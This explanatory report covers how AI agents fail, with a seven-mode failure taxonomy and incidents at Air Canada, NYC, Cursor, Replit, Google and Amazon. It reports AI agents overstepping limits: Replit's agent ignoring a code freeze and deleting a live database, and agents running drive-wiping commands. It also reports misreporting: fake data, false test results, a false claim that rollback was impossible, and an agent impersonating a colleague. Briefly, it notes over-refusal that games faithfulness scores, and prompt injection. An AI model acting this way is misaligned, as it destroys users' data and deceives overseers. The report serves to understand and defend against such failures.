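# How AI agents built in 2024 and 2025 fail, and the shared lists of failures and fixes

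## How an AI agent works and the seven ways it commonly fails

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, carries them out through software tools, reads the results and repeats until it reaches a stopping point. Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, says more briefly that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". With a chatbot that only answers, a person reads the text and decides what to do with it, but an agent's text can trigger a database query, a file edit, an email or a refund before anyone has read it.

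An agent's mistakes can therefore do more than mislead people with a false answer. A wrong action, such as deleting the wrong file, can be irreversible, as *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) points out. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites an incident in which OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, bought something without first getting its user's confirmation.

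Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, published in December 2024, named customer support and coding as especially promising uses. A support agent can look up an order and issue a refund, and a coding agent can get quick feedback from automated tests. Developers also built teams of agents, such as Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator directs a web surfer, a file reader, a coder and an agent that runs terminal commands.

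### One small task, step by step

Suppose a user asks an agent to find a time next week to meet a colleague, Sarah, and to send the invitation. The run might go like this:

1. The scaffold, the ordinary code around the model, assembles the context: standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools (one reads calendars, one sends invitations) and the user's request.
2. The scaffold sends this text to the model. The model can reply with a final message or with a tool call, and here it requests the user's own calendar for Monday to Friday.
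3. The scaffold fetches the calendar and appends it to the context. The model itself never touches the calendar service.
4. The scaffold sends the longer context back to the model, which now requests Sarah's calendar. The scaffold fetches and appends that too.
5. With both calendars in the context, the model picks Tuesday at two o'clock and calls the invitation tool. The calendar service returns a confirmation, and the scaffold appends it.
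6. The model writes a message to the user saying that the meeting is set. Because this reply contains no tool call, the scaffold ends the loop.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Within a turn, each new prompt contains the entire previous prompt plus whatever has happened since. The prompt keeps growing, but a model can only take in a limited amount of text at once. When the conversation passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items meant to represent it. Later steps have to work without any detail that the shorter list leaves out.

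The basic loop ends when the model stops requesting tools, without checking whether Sarah has an invitation. Developers often cap the number of rounds, which prevents endless runs but doesn't check whether the task is complete either.

Anthropic calls a system an "agent" only if the model directs the process, and calls a system with a fixed code path a "workflow". A workflow for this task would always read both calendars and then send. In an agent, the model chooses the order, which helps when nobody can predict the steps, but it can also choose the wrong one.

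### The model and the scaffold

Many developers say "harness" where others say "scaffold", and Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) describes how blurred such terms have become. The important distinction is between the model, which produces text, and the rest of the agent.

Either the model or the scaffold can be at fault. If the invitation goes out for an hour when Sarah is busy, the model may have misread her calendar, or the scaffold may have supplied the times in the wrong time zone or cut off a long result before the entries for Tuesday afternoon. Sarah sees the same bad invitation in each case, and only the trace, the full record of the run, can show which error occurred.

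Anthropic's engineers ran into a mild example while building a coding agent. The model kept making mistakes with relative file paths after the agent had moved out of the root directory. They changed the tool to require absolute paths, and the mistakes stopped without any change to the model.

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) scanned a public collection of failed runs for *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. In 26 of 58 Magentic-One runs, the model provider's content filter had crashed the orchestrator. In 25 of those 26, the scaffold then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. Human labellers had blamed an agent other than the orchestrator in 21 of those 25.

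Papers disagree about how much the scaffold matters in general. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) argues that the effect is large. It cites a coding benchmark on which Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of tasks under one scaffold and 34% under another, while GPT-5 fell from 46% to 12%. But *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a benchmark on which scores spanned 4.9 points across five scaffolds running the same model, and 16.8 points across twelve models under the same scaffold. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) compares scores across many benchmarks and finds that the range between models is 5.2 times as large as the range between scaffolds.

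These findings are probably compatible. A scaffold that suits the task badly can halve a good model's score, but among reasonable scaffolds the choice of model usually matters more. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviewed 27 papers and found that adding more scaffolding does not consistently improve reliability.

### Why an early mistake spreads

Suppose that at the start of step 5, before it calls the invitation tool, the model misreads Sarah's calendar and writes that she is free on Tuesday. That sentence enters the context, and the loop has no built-in way to mark it as a guess rather than a checked fact. The model then bases its next action on the error and sends a bad invitation, even though that action is reasonable given what the context says.

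Wang, Wen and colleagues describe a run in which this went much further. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where a code repository was. Logged in to the company chat as an administrator, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to somebody else. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting for a reply, which would have been reasonable if Alex had received the message.

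The same team traced 95 failed runs back to their earliest fault. In the runs where they could measure its position, the median fault occurred 18% of the way through. In 72% of all 95 runs, something in the trace contradicted the mistaken belief before the end, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. Claude labelled the runs, and the team did not have people check the full records. They compared Claude's starting points with older human labels of the decisive mistake, and the two were within one step of each other in 59% of cases. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but the pattern of early faults and ignored evidence is pronounced.

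In a team of agents, the false statement also spreads from one agent to another. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) models this as adoption, in which one agent's output becomes part of another's context and the second agent builds on it as a premise.

Old errors can also make new ones more likely. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that paired common words with numbers, then named a word each turn and asked for the running total. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge. The researchers then rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong. The larger that share, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Accuracy fell somewhat even when all the earlier answers were correct, so length alone caused part of the decline. Larger models had the same weakness, but "thinking" models, which reason at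 length before they answer, largely did not.

In *The Cost of Failure*, Wang, An and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on agents in a simulated household. They resumed unfinished runs from identical states and inserted either failed actions with their error messages or neutral text of the same length. One inserted failure lowered the success rate by 4.3 to 4.7 percentage points. Across the matched comparisons, failures lowered it by 1.9 to 3.8 points more than neutral text did. The effect is modest, but it comes from the record of failure alone, since the household had not changed.

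### The arithmetic of long tasks

Long tasks are hard because each step adds another chance of failure. If a task needs *n* steps, each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, and no error can be repaired, the whole task succeeds with probability *p*^*n*.

| Success per step | 20 steps | 70 steps | Steps at which success falls below half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 3% | 14 |
| 99% | 82% | 49% | 69 |
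| 99.9% | 98% | 93% | 693 |

The last column follows from solving *p*^*n* = 0.5, which gives *n* = ln 0.5 / ln *p*. Sinha and colleagues draw the optimistic conclusion from this formula that when steps are already reliable, a small further gain makes a much longer task possible. Raising the reliability of each step from 99% to 99.9% multiplies the task length by ten.

Real steps are not independent, however, so the actual completion rate can be higher or lower than the formula predicts. For example, an agent might use its calendar tool correctly at every step on 95% of tasks and incorrectly at every step on the other 5%. Its average success rate per step is 95%, and it completes 95% of twenty-step tasks, whereas the formula predicts 36%. Errors that cause further errors have the opposite effect, because they make later steps less reliable than earlier ones.

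Recovery changes the result even more. Wang, Wen and colleagues illustrate this with a model in which a run is clean, contaminated by an error, or permanently failed. Each step has a 3% chance of contaminating a clean run, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance per step of failing permanently. Without recovery, about 5% of runs are clean after 100 steps (0.97^100). If each step also gives a contaminated run a 25% chance of recovering, the figure rises to about 60%. The numbers are invented, but they show how much depends on noticing and repairing mistakes. Agents were already improving at this by early 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) reports that newer models adapted to mistakes, whereas an older one repeated failed actions.

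It has been an open question whether the agents tested so far follow the simple formula. Kwa and colleagues measured the length of a task by the time a skilled person needs for it. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) suggests that a constant risk of failure per minute of that time could explain their results. Each agent would then have a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and it would succeed 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long. Kwa and colleagues found that the tasks agents completed 80% of the time were only a sixth to a quarter as long as those they completed half the time.

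Ord concluded in 2026 that the risk probably declines as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that such curves cannot establish this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant risk, can produce the same shape. In Zhao's experiments, two models did worse on the same opening steps when those steps belonged to a task twice as long. The formula is therefore best used as a baseline and is a poor guide to how any particular agent will do.

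### Seven failure modes

*Awesome AI Agent Failures*, a community-maintained public list, sorts what goes wrong into seven failure modes. The examples below are the list's own.

| Failure mode | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tool hallucination | A tool returns false information and the agent relies on it | A document-search tool returns an invented answer |
| Response hallucination | The final answer contradicts or goes beyond what the tools returned | A tool gives Nvidia's 2023 revenue as $26.97 billion; the agent reports $16.3 billion |
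| Goal misinterpretation | The agent pursues something other than what the user meant | A user wants an itinerary for Paris and gets one for the French Riviera |
| Plan generation failure | The agent has the right goal but a flawed plan | The agent invites Sarah first and checks her calendar afterwards |
| Incorrect tool use | The agent picks the wrong tool or gives it invalid inputs | An email agent deletes 10,000 customer inquiries instead of archiving them |
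| Verification and termination failure | The agent stops too early, or gets stuck in a loop | A user asks for three articles on gene editing and gets one |
| Prompt injection | Someone's crafted text overrides the agent's instructions | A customer gets a car dealer's chatbot to offer a $76,000 vehicle for $1 |

The two kinds of hallucination are easy to tell apart from a trace. In a tool hallucination, the tool's result is already false, while in a response hallucination the result is right but the final answer departs from it. Future AGI, a vendor, instead uses "tool hallucination" for an agent calling a nonexistent function, which fits better under incorrect tool use in the list.

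Verification failures can be hard to notice when the agent's final message sounds confident. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that says it has booked a flight. The booking succeeded only if the reservation exists in the airline's database. Similarly, the meeting agent's last message should be checked against Sarah's calendar.

The list attributes prompt injection to malicious users, but the injected instructions can also come from a web page or document that a tool fetches. That text goes into the same context as the user's request, and the model may follow instructions in it.

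A single run can have several of these labels, and a label describes a symptom more often than a cause. Wang, Wen and colleagues found the same with a different set of labels. They marked 44 failed runs with "incorrect verification", meaning that a check took place but passed bad work. In 16 of those runs, the problem began with an invented fact, which requiring sources might have caught. In six, it began with a garbled handoff between agents, and the check would have needed to cover whether the agents were working on the right task.

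## Air Canada's chatbot: false answers given to customers

In February 2024, in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, British Columbia's small-claims tribunal, the Civil Resolution Tribunal, ordered Air Canada to compensate Jake Moffatt, a passenger who had relied on a false answer from the chatbot on the airline's website. Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022, and the same day Moffatt searched the website for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto at the airline's reduced bereavement rate. The chatbot replied that people who need to travel immediately "or have already travelled" could apply for that rate "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued". The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to the airline's policy, which ruled out requests made after the trip.

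Moffatt also phoned the airline that day, and a representative said the reduced fare would be about $380 each way. There was no evidence that the representative said whether Moffatt could apply for it afterwards. Moffatt bought a ticket to Toronto for $794.98 and, a few days later, a ticket home for $845.38. Moffatt applied for the reduction on November 17. When Moffatt sent in a screenshot of the chatbot's reply the following February, an Air Canada representative admitted that it contained "misleading words" but pointed out the link. The airline offered a $200 coupon instead of the refund.

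The chatbot only answered a question; it did not sell a ticket or refuse a refund. The loss occurred because a customer believed the answer and spent money based on it.

### The airline's defence and the award

To prove negligent misrepresentation, Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that it had negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". Rivers considered the chatbot part of the website and the airline responsible for everything on it.

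Air Canada's argument about the link was stronger, because the link led to the correct policy. Rivers rejected it because the airline did not explain why the linked page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada also relied on terms in its tariff, the contract that governs its fares, but never supplied the text. The ruling therefore does not settle whether a clear and properly documented contract term would succeed as a defense.

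Moffatt had claimed $880. Rivers added taxes and charges to the $380 fares, concluded that the two flights should have cost $979.48, and subtracted this from the $1,630.36 that Moffatt was said to have paid. This left $650.88 in damages. Interest of $36.14 and tribunal fees of $125 brought the total to $812.02. The two ticket prices in the decision add up to $1,640.36, so the award looks $10 too low. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), by the lawyer Barry Sookman, describes the decision as an incremental development of earlier law on pre-programmed tools.

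The chatbot may have been only such a tool. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, and the conversation took place before the release of ChatGPT. The reply could have been a stock text that somebody at the airline wrote and nobody corrected, although people often cite the case as an AI hallucination.

### New York City's chatbot and Cursor's "Sam"

In autumn 2023 New York City launched a generative AI chatbot for business owners, promising trusted information from more than 2,000 of the city's web pages. In March 2024 journalists asked it whether businesses could take workers' tips or refuse cash, and whether landlords could discriminate against tenants who pay with housing vouchers. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024) reports that it answered yes to all three. The first two are illegal, and so is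 the third except in rare circumstances.

The city responded by warning users more prominently to double-check answers through the links provided and not to treat answers as professional advice. Rivers had declined to put that burden of double-checking on Moffatt a few weeks earlier. When a reporter then asked the chatbot whether it was suitable for professional business advice, it replied that it was. The city had taken it offline by February 4, 2026, after a new mayor called it "functionally unusable", according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026).

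In April 2025, customers of Cursor, an AI code editor, complained that the program logged them out when they switched devices. A reply signed "Sam" told one of them that Cursor allowed "one device per subscription as a core security feature" (quoted in eWeek). Sam was a bot, and the company had no such rule. A software fault that appeared on slow connections caused the logouts, according to a report from The Register reproduced in Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) describes reports of customers cancelling their subscriptions.

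Cursor's case differs from the other two because the bot had no correct policy to find. The company had not yet diagnosed the fault, so the bot should have replied that support did not know the cause. Cursor refunded the developer who had raised the problem and began to label AI-written replies. The labels may make customers more cautious without making the replies more accurate.

### Two routes to a false answer

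A false answer can come from wrong material (a tool hallucination) or from misstating the right material (a response hallucination). The Nvidia example in *Awesome AI Agent Failures* is a response hallucination. A tool that looks up income statements returns $26.97 billion, but the model writes $16.3 billion, about 40% too low.

Suppose instead that the tool had returned $16.3 billion and the model had repeated it. The user would read the same false sentence, but comparing the answer with the tool's result would not expose the error as it does in the first case. Somebody would have to correct the data. Even an answer that matches the tool's correct result can mislead. Nvidia's 2023 financial year ended in January 2023, so $26.97 billion is the wrong figure for a user who means the calendar year.

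Often the search and the model both fail. LlamaIndex makes software for such systems, and its documentation, the *RAG Failure Mode Checklist*, describes searches that return passages that share keywords with the question but don't contain the answer. The model then makes up a plausible answer.

### Retrieval from one authoritative source

Developers usually supply a model with facts through retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Software splits the company's documents into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts the customer's question the same way and picks the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. The scaffold puts those passages into the context and instructs the model to answer only from them.

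For a refund policy, the company would keep one record and generate both the web page and the chatbot's passages from it, so that a correction reaches both at once. After the Moffatt case, the law firm Manatt's *AI Gone Wild* similarly recommends regular reviews to keep a chatbot's information consistent with posted policies. This advice is sensible, but it is not based on a test. It also addresses only errors in the source material, and New York's experience shows that official sources do not guarantee correct answers.

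How often models misstate correct material depends on the model, the task and the method of counting. *MAM-AI* (2026), which describes a medical question-answering system for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, tested models that had been given the right passages for each question. Each combination of model and prompt produced 2,989 answers. A large Qwen model hallucinated in 0.97% to 3.71% of its answers, depending on the prompt. Gemma 4, which is small enough to run on the user's own device, did about as well. The older Gemma 3n hallucinated roughly twice as often as Gemma 4. Changing the model affected the hallucination rate much more than changing the prompt did.

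A hallucination rate means little unless its definition is given. For the figures above, one model flagged suspect answers and GPT-5 judged which flags were correct. Under another counting method, the same Qwen model's rate was 96.0%, mainly because its long answers went beyond the few passages used for the check.

Long documents seem to be harder to summarise accurately. Vectara, a company that sells a hallucination checker, published a tougher version of its public leaderboard in late 2025. Models had to summarise more than 7,700 articles, using only each article's text. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did best, hallucinating in 3.3% of its summaries. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4 exceeded 10%, and Gemini 3 Pro reached 13.6%, so strong reasoning models were not the most faithful. Vectara has a commercial interest in showing that hallucinations are common, and it counted them with its own checker,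 so the rates include the checker's mistakes.

### Checking each sentence against its source

A consistency checker is a model that scores how well a source text supports a statement. Vectara's scores run from 0 to 1, and the company counts anything below 0.5 as a hallucination. In the Nvidia example, the source is the tool's result and the statement is "Nvidia's revenue in 2023 was $16.3 billion". A good checker should score this pair near 0. It needs no other information about Nvidia, because it only compares the statement with the source.

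Vectara's leaderboard scores each summary as a whole. A support system can instead score each sentence of an answer separately, so that correct sentences don't mask a false one. Sentences often depend on their neighbours, so the software must, for example, replace "it" in "You can claim it within 90 days" with the name of the refund before checking the sentence. If a sentence scores too low, the scaffold can delete it, ask the model for a new answer or send the case to a person. A higher cut-off catches more false sentences but also blocks more correct ones. For figures, ordinary code can compare the number in the answer with the number the tool returned.

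Researchers have tested checkers more thoroughly than any of the other fixes, with mixed results. Vectara announced in *HHEM 2.1* that its checker outperformed GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 at detecting hallucinations. But *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), which also came partly from Vectara, presents FaithJudge, a method that agrees with human judgments notably better than existing automated checkers do. FaithJudge shows a large language model several earlier responses to the same source, with hallucinations labelled by people, before the model judges a new response. According to the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025), specially trained detectors such as Vectara's struggle on FaithBench, a difficult set of summaries by ten models in which people have labelled the hallucinations.

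FaithJudge needs human-labeled answers for each source. An airline could label a few dozen answers about its bereavement policy and reuse them for months, but it couldn't label answers in advance about the result of a database query that an agent runs for one customer.

A checker's recall is the share of false answers that it catches, and its precision is the share of its alarms that are correct. Wizwand's *Answer-level hallucination detection on RAGTruth ++*, a table of benchmark results from March 2026, lists Vectara's checker with a precision of 100% but a recall of only 26.9%. A newer method, RT4CHART, had a precision of 84.5% and a recall of 71.8%.

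If a support bot gives 1,000 answers and 50 are false, a recall of 26.9% would stop about 13 of them and let 37 through, while a recall of 71.8% would stop about 36 and let 14 through. RT4CHART would also stop some correct answers. If false answers were rarer than in the benchmark, its precision would probably be lower, because there would be more correct answers to flag by mistake. These tests measure detection on prepared examples, not how many fewer customers end up misinformed.

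### Fixed wording, refusals and hand-over to staff

For terms that bind the company, the safest design may be to stop the model from writing the answer. The model only classifies the question, for example as one about bereavement refunds, and the scaffold sends a text that the company's lawyers have approved. Code fills in details such as a deadline or a price from a database. The model can still choose the wrong text, and an unusual case may not fit any of the approved texts. An approved text can also go out of date, as may have happened at Air Canada, so this design still needs the single maintained record. The design is still a proposal, and nobody has measured its benefits in any of these cases.

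A system can also decline to answer when its sources don't contain the answer, as Cursor's bot should have done. Models vary widely in how reliably they do this. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) tested them with questions about entities that did not exist in the documents supplied. With about 32,000 tokens (word pieces) of documents, GLM-4.5 invented nothing. GLM-4.6 invented answers to 10.2% of such questions with shorter documents and to 78.6% with longer ones. One Qwen model improved from 40.9% to 15.2% as the text grew, but most models got worse, which is a reason to supply a few relevant passages instead of the whole policy library.

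Instructing a model not to make things up helps, but it can also make the model refuse questions it should answer. In *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026), such instructions brought most models close to perfect faithfulness, but GPT-5 mini achieved this partly by refusing questions whose answers were in the text. Refusals don't lower a faithfulness score, so a useless model that refused every question would score perfectly.

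New York City's chatbot had this problem by 2025. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) cites a city review in which the chatbot failed to answer 23 of 48 questions it should have answered. When auditors asked about business trash disposal, it replied that it had no information, but it gave a detailed answer when they repeated the question. The city put the chatbot's accuracy above 95%. The auditors recalculated the rate from the number of questions asked and got 84.8% to 92.7% for August 2025.

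A refusal is more useful if it connects the customer to a staff member. The scaffold can hand over a conversation when the checker's score is low, when the customer repeats a question, or whenever the subject is a refund or a legal right. It should include the retrieved passages so that staff can see where the answer came from. Manatt also recommends a formal procedure for when a chatbot's answer conflicts with official policy. This section cites no published test of either measure, and Moffatt's experience shows that contact with staff is not enough. One Air Canada employee discussed the fare without the error coming to light, and another acknowledged the error three months later but did not grant the refund.

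## Replit's deleted database: destructive commands

In July 2025, an AI agent on Replit, a service that builds software from plain-English instructions, deleted the live database of an app that Jason Lemkin was building. Lemkin is an investor and the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs. The agent could run database commands itself, unlike Air Canada's chatbot, which only answered a question.

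### The sequence of events

Lemkin liked Replit at first. He was "vibe coding", which means describing what the software should do and letting a model write the code. On July 12 he wrote that he had built a prototype in a few hours. By July 17 he had run up $607.70 in charges on top of his $25 monthly plan, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data* (2025). The Stack reports that the agent ran on two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

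Lemkin then complained that the agent was covering up bugs with fake data, fake reports and false test results. In a video, he said it had filled a database with 4,000 fictional people. He had also declared a "code and action freeze", telling the agent in the chat to change nothing without his permission, but it kept making changes.

During the freeze, the agent deleted the production database, which held the app's live data. Lemkin dated the deletion to July 17 in a post the next day, reproduced in Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database*. The Register's chronology dates it to July 18. Fortune (2025) reported that data on more than 1,200 executives and more than 1,190 companies was lost. In its own account, the company, SaaStr, counted 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles.

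The agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database, so a rollback, which returns an app to an earlier saved state, was impossible. On July 19 Lemkin reported that the rollback had worked. The next day he tried another freeze and posted that nobody could enforce one on such a service. Seconds after that post, the agent broke the freeze again.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied publicly on July 20. He called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced that Replit had begun separating development and production databases. NDTV quotes him promising a refund and a postmortem. He also promised a planning mode in which users could talk to the agent without risking their code.

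### What Replit confirmed and what the agent said about itself

Masad confirmed that Replit's agent had deleted data from the production database while working in development. NDTV reported the loss of an entire code base, but his statement does not support that. In its later announcement of separate databases, which PulseAugur excerpts, Replit acknowledged that apps had until then used a single database for both development and live customer data, which had made the deletion possible. Lemkin's company admits that it had never imagined such an arrangement.

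The claim about rollback was false. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback that included database changes. Neon, the company whose database technology Replit used, had also advertised checkpoints that saved both code and data. According to TechTarget, Masad explained that the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs". Without a source, the model probably made up a plausible answer, as Cursor's support bot had done a few months earlier, rather than trying to hide the truth.

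The cause of the deletion is much less certain. Lemkin did not publish his exact prompts or the whole sequence of events, so outsiders have no trace to examine. The usual explanation comes from the agent, which wrote that it had "panicked" when database queries came back empty. It also rated the severity of its actions at 95 out of 100. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes the agent's admission of "a catastrophic error in judgment".

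These replies are not evidence of what caused the deletion. A model writes an explanation the way it writes any other text, by continuing the conversation. By then the conversation included the deletion and the customer's angry messages, so a remorseful confession was a likely continuation. The model can reread the commands in its context, but the context doesn't include the calculations that selected them. The blog AI Weirdness demonstrated the problem by falsely telling ChatGPT that it had advised hiring a giraffe as chief executive, and ChatGPT apologised for the advice.

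Parts of the Replit confession were also wrong. The agent wrote that it had destroyed "months of work", although Lemkin had been building with Replit for little more than a week. Lemkin later told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's statements about the database instead of relying on them.

Asking an agent why it did something can still be useful. One commenter in a Hacker News discussion reproduced by frontpage argued that a model can search a very long context faster than a person. It might find, for example, that the scaffold never passed on an error message. Its answer would still need to be checked against the trace. A proper test of the "panic" explanation would restart the agent many times from just before the deletion, with and without the empty query results, and compare how often it deleted the data.

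### Why the freeze did not hold

Lemkin's freeze consisted of sentences in the agent's context, which influenced the model's next tool call along with the task, the error messages and everything else there. They probably made a destructive command less likely, but nothing in the software prevented one. SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters, but these also only added text to the context.

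The database server enforces permissions outside the model. When the model requests a deletion, the scaffold sends the command to the database under the agent's account. If that account has no right to delete, the server returns an error. Neither the model's reasoning nor instructions that an outsider has planted in its context affect this check. The protection can fail only if an administrator has set the permissions wrongly or the agent can find another account with more permissions.

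Replit has since moved the most important restriction out of the prompt. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the production database. It can read live data only through a read replica, a continually updated copy that accepts no changes. If this had been in place in July 2025, the same command could have destroyed only development data.

The planning mode is a weaker remedy for the problem of enforcing a code freeze. SaaStr welcomes it as a way to keep talking to the agent during a freeze, but doubts that it enforces one. A user who leaves the mode so the agent can make one small change again relies on instructions to protect everything else.

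### Gemini CLI and Antigravity

Within days of the Replit incident, Google's Gemini CLI, an agent that runs commands in a terminal, destroyed files belonging to product manager Anuraag Gupta. He had asked it to rename a folder and move the contents into a new subfolder. This case is better documented than Replit's because Gupta filed a bug report with what he presented as the full session log. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* links to the report.

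WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) follows Gupta's analysis, in which the agent's command to create the new folder failed, but the agent began moving files as if it had worked. When the destination folder doesn't exist, the Windows move command renames the file to the folder's name. Each file therefore replaced the one before it, and only the last survived.

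The agent did make one check, according to Vanlightly's *Remediation*. It listed the original folder, found no files there and announced that this stage was complete. But the folder would be empty whether the move had succeeded or had overwritten the files. Listing the destination before the move would have exposed the error while all the files still existed.

An Ars Technica report, quoted in Slashdot's *Two Major AI Coding Tools Wiped Out User Data*, attributes both July incidents to confabulation, meaning that the models invented successful operations and then built on them. This explanation fits Gemini CLI well but Replit less well, because the known confabulation in the Replit case, the claim about rollback, came after the deletion.

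In November 2025 another Google product, the coding tool Antigravity, wiped a whole drive belonging to a Greek photographer identified in the press only as Tassos M. He wanted a program to sort photographs by rating. While clearing temporary project files, the agent ran the Windows command "rmdir /s /q d:\", according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1433*. The "/s" deletes everything below the named folder, the "/q" suppresses the confirmation prompt, and "d:\" is the entire drive.

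Tassos had switched on Turbo mode, in which Antigravity runs commands without asking the user. The Register's *Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence* (2025) reports that the deletion bypassed the Recycle Bin and that he could not recover the files, though he had copies of most of them on another drive. He accepted part of the blame but also faulted the design for having no guard against obviously dangerous commands. Google said it was investigating.

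Later reports from users describe almost the same command. *CRITICAL BUG*, a post on Google's developer forum, says Antigravity erased most of a C: drive on July 21, 2026, after its user asked it to delete the session's working folders. The command in the agent's own account ends in a lone backslash, which Windows interprets as the top of the current drive. The user first called the files unrecoverable but later wrote that cloud copies had saved most of them. *Agent's mis-quoted rmdir command recursively deleted my entire C:\ drive*, a post on Cursor's forum, attributes the deletion to badly nested quotation marks that shortened a folder's path to "C:\". That agent was running commands automatically and deleted about 200 gigabytes.

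Google and Cursor have not confirmed the details of these two accounts, but the error is plausible, and simple code could catch it. Before running a recursive deletion, the scaffold can work out the full path and block the command if the path is the top of a drive or lies outside the project. A filter that only checks for "rmdir" would be less reliable, because an agent can delete the same files with a short Python script.

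### Amazon's Kiro

In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had caused a 13-hour interruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, in December 2025. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, engineers had let Kiro change a system that customers use to manage their costs, and the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption affected parts of mainland China.

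Amazon rejected this account of the cause. A spokesperson blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI" in a statement to CRN, quoted in *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* quotes the company calling the involvement of AI tools a "coincidence". Amazon argued in a published reply that the same fault could occur with any developer tool or with manual work. It also said that no customers had enquired about the interruption and denied the newspaper's claim of a second incident at AWS.

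The two accounts conflict less than Amazon's wording suggests. An access role with too many rights explains why the deletion was possible, but not why it was attempted, and Amazon does not deny in its reply that Kiro chose to delete. An engineer with the same rights might have repaired the environment instead. Amazon's remedy, mandatory peer review for production access, does address the access problem it identified.

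Amazon published a second rebuttal in March, after reports that AI-written code had caused outages on its shopping site. It acknowledged that one of those incidents involved AI tools but said the cause was unrelated to them and that its systems had let a user error spread further than it should have. Corey Quinn, a commentator on AWS, mocked both rebuttals and wrote in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (2026) that the company's communications had moved from "informing" to "coping". Without Kiro's trace, outsiders cannot tell how much the agent's choice contributed.

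Smaller organisations had similar accidents. Fortune (2026) reports that an agent erased the production system of a developer named Grigorev after he had removed safety checks. AWS support staff helped him restore the system.

### One delete request, safeguard by safeguard

Suppose an app's live database holds 1,240 contacts, including 40 test entries. A user asks the agent to delete the test entries. The model writes a delete command but leaves out the condition that limits it to those entries, so the command covers all 1,240 contacts. An instruction to be careful with live data may not prevent this, because the user did ask for a deletion. Each safeguard below gets this same command, on the assumption that the earlier ones are missing or have failed.

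With **separate databases**, the agent works on a development copy, so the command empties the copy and the real contacts survive. The user notices the empty list and fixes the command before anyone runs it on live data. This protection fails if the agent can find a connection to the live database. The agent can read the user's stored secrets, and Replit advises users in its documentation to check those secrets for database connections they have added themselves.

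Under **least privilege**, the agent's account can read contacts but cannot delete them, so the server refuses the command if it still reaches the live database. When a task requires deletion, an administrator can grant a temporary right that covers only the test entries. Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* reports that Kiro instead inherited its operator's permissions, which were wider than expected.

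A **sandbox** is an isolated environment, such as a virtual machine, that contains only the files and connections the task needs. If it has no network route to the live database, the agent's command cannot reach the database. Similarly, an agent confined to a copy of the project folder could not have reached the Antigravity user's D: drive. However, a sandbox does not protect what is inside it, and the files that Gemini CLI destroyed were the ones it was supposed to reorganise. Developers often rely on the version-control tool Git to undo such damage, but a commenter in the Hacker News discussion noted that an agent can delete Git's own folder as easily as any other. Developers therefore need a second copy of the Git history elsewhere.

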